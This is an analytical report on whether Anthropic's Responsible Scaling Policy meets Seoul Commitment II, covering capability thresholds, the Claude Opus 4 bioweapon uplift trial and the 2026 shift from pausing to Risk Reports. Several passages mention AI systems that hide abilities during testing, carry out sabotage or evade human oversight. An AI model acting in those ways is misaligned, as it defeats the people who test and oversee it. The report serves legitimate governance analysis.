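# Anthropic and Seoul Commitment II: Defining Intolerable-Risk Thresholds

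## What the commitment asks and what Anthropic claims

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They cover frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In Commitment II, each company promised to define the threshold at which a severe risk from one of its models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to check whether its models had reached that threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was one of the sixteen. It already had a policy on catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it says helps it keep this promise.

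### The summit and the deadline

The Seoul summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, followed a first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories. Ten were North American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI, Inflection AI and Cohere. Mistral AI was the only European company. Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai came from East Asia, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East. The UK government added more names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

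The companies had until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The UK government set the same deadline for companies to take outside input on the thresholds and release them.

The text describes the promises as voluntary. There is no penalty for breaking them and no named referee. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them on the day but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Enforcement depends almost entirely on outsiders holding each company to the limits it writes down, which works only if they can tell when the company has crossed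 one.

### Commitment II, part by part

In two of Commitment II's five sentences, the companies say they "will" set thresholds and assess their models against them. The other three are weaker, describing only what "should" be true of the thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a plain-text copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has the full wording.

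The thresholds mark where severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Mitigation is part of the definition, so a model can have a dangerous ability and still pose a tolerable risk if its safeguards are good enough. To apply a threshold, a company must decide both where the danger begins and which safeguards are adequate. The signatories left "severe", "adequately" and "intolerable" undefined, so each company defines them for itself, and two companies could set very different limits while both complying with the commitment's wording. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the thresholds at the time as "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate mitigation.

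Companies promised to assess whether a model has breached a threshold and to monitor "how close a model or system is to such a breach". They therefore need some measure of how far a model is from the threshold, not just a yes-or-no test, presumably so that they have time to build safeguards before they need them.

The "should" sentences contain four further expectations:

- Companies should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so for Anthropic it is the United States. Who else counts as trusted, and when consulting a government is appropriate, the company decides.
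- Thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which the home government is a party. Shared thresholds did not yet exist in May 2024. The law firm behind Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reported that 27 nations, the United States among them, and the European Union had set themselves the ambition of developing some, with proposals due around the time of the French summit.
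- Companies should explain how they decided on the thresholds. A bare list of limits, with no account of why the line sits where it does, would leave this part undone.
- Companies should give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. This is the most concrete demand of the four. Naming a category of danger, such as biological weapons, is not obviously the same as describing a situation.

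A note at the end of the document lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other relevant factors. A capability threshold describes an ability beyond which a system poses too much risk. A risk threshold states the unacceptable amount of risk directly. In an example from *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper describes risk thresholds as more principled but more difficult. Anthropic built its policy on capabilities, and that choice alone does not breach Commitment II.

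The same note includes a condition for every kind of threshold: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A threshold fails this condition if it is too vague for anyone to determine whether a model has crossed it. The signatories did not specify who must be able to make that assessment. Under Commitment II, the company makes it. But in Commitment VII, the companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the earlier commitments, except where the information would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Outsiders can therefore reasonably expect to follow a company's reasoning, though not necessarily to repeat its tests.

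Under Commitment III, companies explain how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Under Commitment IV, they set out what they will do if a model's risks reach a threshold. They will continue developing or deploying the model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

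### How far a company may change its approach

The signatories also say that, because the science is changing, their approaches to meeting the three broad outcomes under which the eight commitments are grouped "may evolve in the future". When their approaches change, they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates".

How much freedom this gives companies depends on what counts as an approach. On a narrow reading, a company may redraw its thresholds or switch from one type to another, but it must always have some. On a broad reading, it may drop thresholds altogether and manage severe risks in another way, as long as it publishes its reasons. The wording supports the broad reading more than one might expect, since the approaches that may evolve are those "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include Commitment II. Only the outcomes stay fixed, and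 the relevant one, that organisations "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", is general. But the broad reading would let any signatory cancel the promise not to deploy just by publishing its reasons, which can hardly be what the two governments thought they had secured.

On either reading, an unannounced change would break the clause, and the only reason it includes for changing course is the state of the science. It doesn't mention competition between companies, which was a main reason Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

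### The Responsible Scaling Policy and AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so it did not write the policy in response to the commitments. The policy followed the general design of a framework from METR. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safety and security measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy is voluntary, like the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic (2026) again called it voluntary when announcing version 3.0.

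The original policy already contained something close to Commitment IV. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The levels of protection are called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and higher-numbered levels have stricter safeguards. Each level includes deployment safeguards, which limit misuse by users, and security safeguards, which protect the model's weights from theft. ASL-2, the baseline, includes training the model to avoid harmful outputs, a usage policy that Anthropic enforces, and security that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, the deployment safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the weights must be highly protected against theft by non-state attackers. ASL-4 security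 would also protect against state attackers.

In the version 2 policies, a model moves from one level to the next when it reaches a Capability Threshold, a predetermined level of ability at which the existing safeguards no longer suffice. For each threshold, Anthropic names the Required Safeguards, the ASL protections that a model with that ability must have. The thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and the automation of AI research.

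The meaning of "ASL" has changed across versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 1.0 the term covered both models and safeguards, and version 2.0 narrowed it to safeguards. Version 3.4 (2026) keeps the term for protections Anthropic already maintains. For future capability levels, Anthropic no longer lists controls in advance because it found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make.

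Anthropic lists nine versions of the policy:

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A further CBRN threshold; the AI research threshold becomes two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower scope for ASL-3 security, with sophisticated insiders left out |
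| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; adds Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk of its models every three to six months |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of Anthropic's board, to request external review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons |
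| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New wording for the automated research threshold; changes to Risk Report rules |

Version 2.0 of the policy was in force at the Paris deadline, and version 2.1 came about seven weeks after the summit. Whether Anthropic met the deadline therefore depends on version 2.0, without the thresholds that the company added or split in March 2025. Version 2.0 was also in force when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the signatories in its Seoul Tracker in February 2025.

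### What Anthropic says about its own compliance

At the summit, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, called the commitments an important step forward and said the company had made rigorous policies a priority. Anthropic did not claim at the summit to have met the commitments.

Anthropic made the claim five months later, in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. At the end of the introduction, in a paragraph that mostly thanks outside groups, it wrote that the policy "also helps satisfy" the voluntary commitments it made to the White House in 2023 and the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024)". The same sentence appears in versions 2.1 and 2.2 (both 2025), and in version 2.2 it links to the British government's page.

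This claim is modest, because "helps satisfy" is weaker than "satisfies" and Anthropic did not single out Commitment II or any other of the eight. Anthropic had removed the sentence by version 3.4 and does not mention the Seoul commitments anywhere in that document.

The company still makes the connection on its Transparency Hub, the section of its website about its safety practices. On the voluntary commitments page, last updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic describes "how we are meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments", but does not separate the commitments it considers met from those it is still working towards. The page lists "Related Commitments" under each topic. The Seoul commitments appear under five topics: the company's safety policies, risk identification, risk assessments, information sharing and public reporting.

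Anthropic's risk identification category comes closest to Commitment II, and the Seoul commitments are the only ones it lists there. In an archived copy from August 2025, Anthropic (2025) cited its capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research under this category. The July 2026 text instead lists chemical and biological weapons production, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. Anthropic still says these thresholds map to "required" mitigations, although in its 2026 policy it separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry.

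The 2026 page also has a second document under the Seoul label, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to meet California's AI safety law, SB 53, and other legal requirements. The framework has its own tiers for judging model capabilities and covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, CBRN weapons and loss of control. A defence of Anthropic's record on Commitment II could now draw on both the framework and the RSP, though Anthropic has not spelled one out.

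Anthropic also does not appear to have published a clause-by-clause mapping, on the Hub or anywhere else. The topic labels are a poor substitute. For example, the section on cybersecurity safeguards has no Seoul label, even though security for model weights is an explicit part of Commitment III. The signatories promised to publish a framework and to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, but they did not promise a mapping. Without one, Anthropic has not said publicly which passage of its policy contains the specific examples of intolerable situations, or which of the people it consulted were the trusted actors. Outside readers have to work this out themselves, and they can disagree about whether Anthropic has addressed a given clause at all.

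## Whether the 2024–2025 capability thresholds count as intolerable-risk thresholds

As written, the Capability Thresholds in version 2 of the RSP fit Commitment II's definition fairly well. But it is hard to tell when a model has crossed one, and Anthropic set no threshold for some dangers.

### The thresholds and their safeguards

Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, has four thresholds. Two concern CBRN weapons and two concern AI research and development (AI R&D) that models carry out themselves. Anthropic pairs each with Required Safeguards:

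| Threshold | What the model can do | Required Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | ASL-3 deployment and ASL-3 security |
| CBRN-4 | "Substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | ASL-4 deployment and security expected; details left to a later update |
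| AI R&D-4 | "Fully automate" the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a reasoned case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | Cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least ASL-4 security, with a similar case expected |

Uplift is how much a model adds to what people could do without it. For CBRN-3, Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. For CBRN-4, Anthropic asks whether the model could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

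AI R&D-5 is the only threshold with a number. Anthropic estimated that the effective training compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It got this figure by multiplying yearly growth of 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after training. A model reaches the threshold if it can cause two years of such growth in one year, 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

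Anthropic worded CBRN-3 in two ways. The main text requires that a model help people make or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it, while the appendix requires only that it help them obtain, produce *or* deploy one. A model that helps with only part of the process could therefore meet the threshold in the appendix but not the one in the main text.

When the Seoul deadline fell in February 2025, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy had only two thresholds, one for CBRN and one for AI R&D. The CBRN threshold had the same wording as the later CBRN-3. A model could reach the AI R&D threshold by either automating the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerating AI development. The policy had no threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and Anthropic was still working out which abilities would call for ASL-4 safeguards.

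None of the version 2 policies set a threshold for cyber operations. Anthropic put the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks under "ongoing assessment", which meant consulting experts, testing models before or after release, and considering limits on who could use the most capable ones. It argued that the right threshold was not yet clear, and that the same abilities might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary.

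### How Anthropic tests a model

Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if its effective compute in risk-relevant domains has grown at least fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. A fourfold increase in effective compute means the model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the earlier model would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computation. Better algorithms count too, so doubling both the computation and the algorithms' efficiency would reach the fourfold mark.

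A model that qualifies goes through comprehensive testing, ideally within about a month. Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, even with improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. It maps the most likely threats and tests versions of the model without safety training, since an attacker might remove or bypass that training. It also informally forecasts how much the results will improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic can treat a model as below both AI R&D thresholds if it cannot complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

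The findings go into a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the evidence is good enough. Before going ahead, they must share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they do not need approval from either.

If Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below a threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed it, apply the ASL-3 safeguards, and test whether the model needs ASL-4. This requirement to show safety goes further than Commitment II, in which the companies promised only to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

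When the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready, Anthropic may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some responses or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those fail, it must withdraw the model or, where the problem is security, delete the weights. It must also pause the training of any model with comparable or greater capabilities. The pause can end once ASL-3 security is in place, even if the safeguards against misuse are not ready.

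### The case for treating them as intolerable-risk thresholds

Anthropic's documents contain the pieces of an argument that these thresholds answer Commitment II, though the company has not put them together:

1. A company may define its thresholds by what a model can do.
2. A model that has reached a Capability Threshold without the Required Safeguards poses an unacceptable risk.
3. So a Capability Threshold marks the point at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be intolerable.

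The signatories' note permits thresholds based on capability, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. CBRN-3 describes how able a novice could become, but not how many novices would try, how many would get past the safeguards or how many people would die. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one runs only on its developer's monitored servers and anyone can download the other.

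On this view, a company that sets a capability threshold has decided how much risk to accept but hasn't stated the amount. Version 2 of the RSP doesn't say what chance of catastrophe Anthropic would tolerate. The Berkeley researchers concede that estimates for rare catastrophes are so uncertain that they may give only a very broad range, not a usable threshold. The researchers recommend combining several kinds of evidence. The objection is a good reason to want more than a capability threshold.

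It is less certain that an unprotected model past the threshold poses an *unacceptable* risk. Anthropic says the Required Safeguards are meant to reduce risk "to acceptable levels", which implies that the risk would be too high without them. But it defines a Capability Threshold as a sign of "a meaningful increase in the level of risk", and a meaningful increase can still be tolerable. Anthropic most likely set the thresholds somewhat below the point where it would call the risk intolerable. That would leave a margin of safety, which Raman and colleagues recommend, and would hardly count against compliance.

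A footnote on competitors is harder to reconcile with the argument. If another developer passed a Capability Threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own Required Safeguards because the risk it added would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's smaller share of the risk would not make the danger to the public more tolerable, and Commitment II has no exception for that case.

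"Significantly help" is also hard to measure. Anthropic admits in its notes to CBRN-3 that it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice. It keeps a list of abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but treats the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. The wording for AI R&D became less precise. In version 2.0, Anthropic would judge the automation of a researcher's work by "performance on representative tasks", but version 2.2 omits this phrase.

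Raman and colleagues propose a stricter standard: a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Their general wording for CBRN weapons, "substantially more useful" than baseline sources, is no clearer than Anthropic's, but they also give numbers. They count a model's risk as intolerable if it raises an attacker's chance of success at any relevant stage of an attack, or the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, by at least 25 percentage points. When evaluators instead compare people with experts, the threshold is halfway from novice to expert level, provided the gain is at least 10 points.

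These numbers are also judgement calls, and the researchers present them as illustrations, but an outsider could check a result against them. They are also lower than some of Anthropic's. Raman and colleagues found a "Red Line" in other Anthropic material at the point where a non-expert reaches expert level, and took this as a sign that Anthropic tolerates more risk than they recommend. The Midas Project has also complained that Anthropic's thresholds are too high.

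### Claude Opus 4 and CBRN-3

Anthropic had to apply CBRN-3 to a difficult case in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not concluded that the model had reached the threshold, but explained in the system card, the testing report that accompanies a release, that it could not rule this out.

A main piece of evidence was an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group used basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the internet-only group, 42% for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported these results as uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant's plan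 contained critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, but close enough to the limit that Anthropic would not rule out CBRN-3. By the Berkeley researchers' measure, the same result, an increase of 38 percentage points, would probably be well past intolerable. The comparison is rough, because Deloitte's rubric may not measure the same things as their scale.

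The trial was also small. Both scores had a margin of 13 points either way, and at the extremes of those margins the true uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times. Raman and colleagues advise running a larger study when the range of uncertainty overlaps the threshold, as it does here.

It is also unclear where Anthropic's thresholds came from. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach that threshold. Anthropic's alternative was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, a model could not reach it from that baseline either. Neither the grading rubric nor the range of possible scores is public.

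The other tests were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 at which Anthropic would count the result as evidence that the model needed ASL-3. It scored 0.72 on the other, in a middle range that called for more evaluation. It outperformed experts on only 17 of 33 questions about bioweapons, and the threshold was more than 80%. Deloitte's specialists found substantially more risk in certain parts of the acquisition process, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Significant help with one stage might be enough to meet CBRN-3 as worded in the appendix, but probably not as worded in the main text.

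Anthropic presented the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. *Activating ASL3 protections* says that Anthropic's policy allows it to apply a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs one, and that it might remove the protections if further study showed Opus 4 to be below the threshold. But the policy also requires the higher standard when Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic therefore had to apply ASL-3 once its tests failed to settle whether Opus 4 was. It had decided after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to build the safeguards before it knew whether it would need them.

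The safeguards did not cover the whole threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the new classifiers, models that screen inputs and outputs and block harmful material, at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American AI safety institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluated nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results. Outsiders therefore have almost nothing with which to check the company's judgement on chemical, nuclear and radiological risks.

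Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days before the release, when version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 must withstand. It argued that the CBRN-3 danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft by an employee. The reasoning is plausible, but the company was free to redefine adequate mitigation shortly before it had to provide it.

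Epoch AI concluded that existing tests do not strongly show that language models can enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 because nobody could rule this out. The rule worked as written in this case, since Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards when the evidence was inconclusive. Epoch AI also found Anthropic's biological testing the most comprehensive among the eight developers it compared. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven companies, lists a trial only for Anthropic, although Meta had run one on its earlier Llama 3 models.

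### The commitment, part by part

For CBRN weapons and automated AI research, Anthropic met the requirement to set thresholds by the deadline. The clearest gap is cyberattacks, which Anthropic listed in the Opus 4 system card among the key areas of potential catastrophic risk. It was possible to write a threshold for them, since Raman and colleagues proposed one in February 2025, set at the point where a model can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. They also thought it might be reasonable to fix a firm line for CBRN weapons first, because patching software is easier than protecting people from a pathogen. Anthropic could argue that the commitment doesn't list which risks need thresholds, but this is not a strong defence for a risk it considers potentially catastrophic.

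The policy is strongest on assessing breaches and monitoring how close a model is to a threshold. Anthropic has a schedule, a set of tests and a rule for inconclusive results, but its measure of distance is weaker. Version 1.0 included a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger point. Version 2.0 replaced this with informal forecasts because the science could not support a precise figure. Anthropic also lengthened the interval for testing accumulated improvements from three months to six, arguing that frequent rounds left too little time to develop better tests.

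Anthropic only partly met the expectation that thresholds be set with input from trusted actors and governments. According to version 2.2 of its policy, it chose which capabilities to prioritise after commissioning research and talking with domain experts, forecasters and other companies. It mentions no government there, though the words "as appropriate" in the commitment probably excuse the omission. The outside experts in Section 7.2 help to develop and conduct assessments of models and safeguards, not to set thresholds. The yearly outside review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Anthropic also promises to notify a US government body when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, but this informs the government without consulting it.

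International agreements gave the thresholds little to align with, since governments had only agreed to develop shared thresholds. FE News' *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples of the severe risks governments had in mind. The first, helping malicious actors acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, closely matches CBRN-3. The second, a model's ability to evade human oversight, has no threshold in version 2, though the case Anthropic must make at AI R&D-4 would address some of the same danger.

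Anthropic explains its choice of dangers better than its choice of where to set the thresholds. It reasons that CBRN-3 abilities could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, with no obvious improvement in defences to offset this. It also shows the arithmetic behind AI R&D-5. But it does not explain how much help is "significant", or why AI research becomes too dangerous without ASL-4 security once progress reaches twice its historical rate.

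The thresholds are least complete in giving specific examples of intolerable situations. The CBRN-3 definition specifies an attacker's education, budget and time, which makes it more specific than a category of danger, but it doesn't describe a full situation. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic withheld the details of the threats it had prioritised to avoid encouraging misuse, and Commitment VII does allow companies to withhold information that would increase risk. However, Raman and colleagues describe a model that hides its abilities during testing, is widely released and then helps a terrorist develop a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic could have published a few examples at that level of detail without helping anyone build a weapon.

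## Whether the thresholds still bind under the 2026 policy

Anthropic still sets thresholds and says whether its models have crossed them, but crossing one without adequate safeguards no longer obliges the company to stop. Version 3.0 of the RSP, a complete rewrite, removed that obligation in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since July 2026, does not restore it.

### Four thresholds, two sets of safeguards

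In version 2, Anthropic paired each Capability Threshold with safeguards it required of itself. In version 3.4, it gives two lists for each threshold: its own plans, and the measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Threshold | What the AI system can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
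|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to create and deploy a new weapon on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | A similar argument that holds even against well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
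| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in its Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated R&D in key domains | Fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security research, full logs of critical AI development, alignment assessments, tougher internal testing | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves, probably with security near SL4 |

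SL4 is the second-highest of five levels of protection for model weights defined by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendations for non-novel weapons and misaligned systems, but doesn't guarantee it. It makes no such forecast for the other two thresholds, where the recommendations are more demanding. For automated R&D it expects only "to lead the industry", a comparison with rivals that gives little indication of how safe its models would be.

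The 2026 policy drops the threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons and still has none for cyberattacks. It also drops the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The new misalignment threshold covers much of the same danger and is probably easier to reach, since it only requires that sabotage be plausible.

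Anthropic has since reworded the threshold for novel weapons. In version 3.0, from February, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the weapons need only be as destructive as COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist. In its June testing report for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model to be below the new threshold but said that a version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Mythos 5 might have crossed the February threshold, which did not require a model to replace a specialist, if the weapons in question were destructive enough.

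### What a doubled pace means

Anthropic meets the automated R&D threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as twice the earlier pace.

"Twice" here means as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient:

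- One normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold.
- Two normal years: 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

A doubled pace is therefore an 81-fold gain in a year, not 18-fold. If computing power still grew only 3-fold, AI would have to help algorithms improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of that, because doubling the input does not necessarily double the progress.

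The 9-fold figure is only an illustration. Version 2 gave an estimated actual growth rate of 35-fold a year, and version 3.0 kept the same 2018–2024 period as its baseline. In version 3.4, Anthropic compares the current pace both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest pace it has observed without that help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely.

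The July revision also covers the case where AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that a steady trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. That definition is defensible, but it excludes a situation in which the company already depends heavily on AI for its research.

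### From stopping to reporting

Under version 2.2, the thresholds limited what Anthropic could do, because it had to hold back a model if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.4 mostly requires Anthropic to report instead, which leaves it free to continue once it has disclosed the problem and explained its decision.

Anthropic's main duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must discuss whether it believes it has crossed any of the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the industry standard for them. It must also estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. When it defends a decision mainly by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This check is new, since version 2 did not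 require either body to approve such decisions.

Outside review is compulsory only when a model has crossed the automated R&D threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

Some duties to delay survive in Appendix A, and they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated R&D threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses if Anthropic loses its lead.
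- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost that Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these rules requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic worries about this situation most and is probably in it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix leaves out, but it does not commit to doing so.

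### The arguments over the change

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic gave up the obligation in anticipation of this situation, which it concedes in the policy "has not yet arisen".

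When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic also gave a scientific reason. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Without convincing evidence, Anthropic could not use its thresholds the way it had hoped to in 2023, to persuade governments and rivals to act.

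Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher safeguard levels alone. RAND describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that would make compliance easy, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity. He expected some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments, but replied that Anthropic could always revise the RSP and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The earlier versions did contain that warning, so the old commitment was weaker than many people remembered. It was still stronger than the new one, because the version 2 exception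 applied when another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic can now fall short of the industry recommendations without having to show that any competitor is in that position.

GovAI narrowly sided with Anthropic, judging that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow in practice. It valued the transparency of the Risk Reports but noted that they rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It worried most that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. It concluded that whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how others react.

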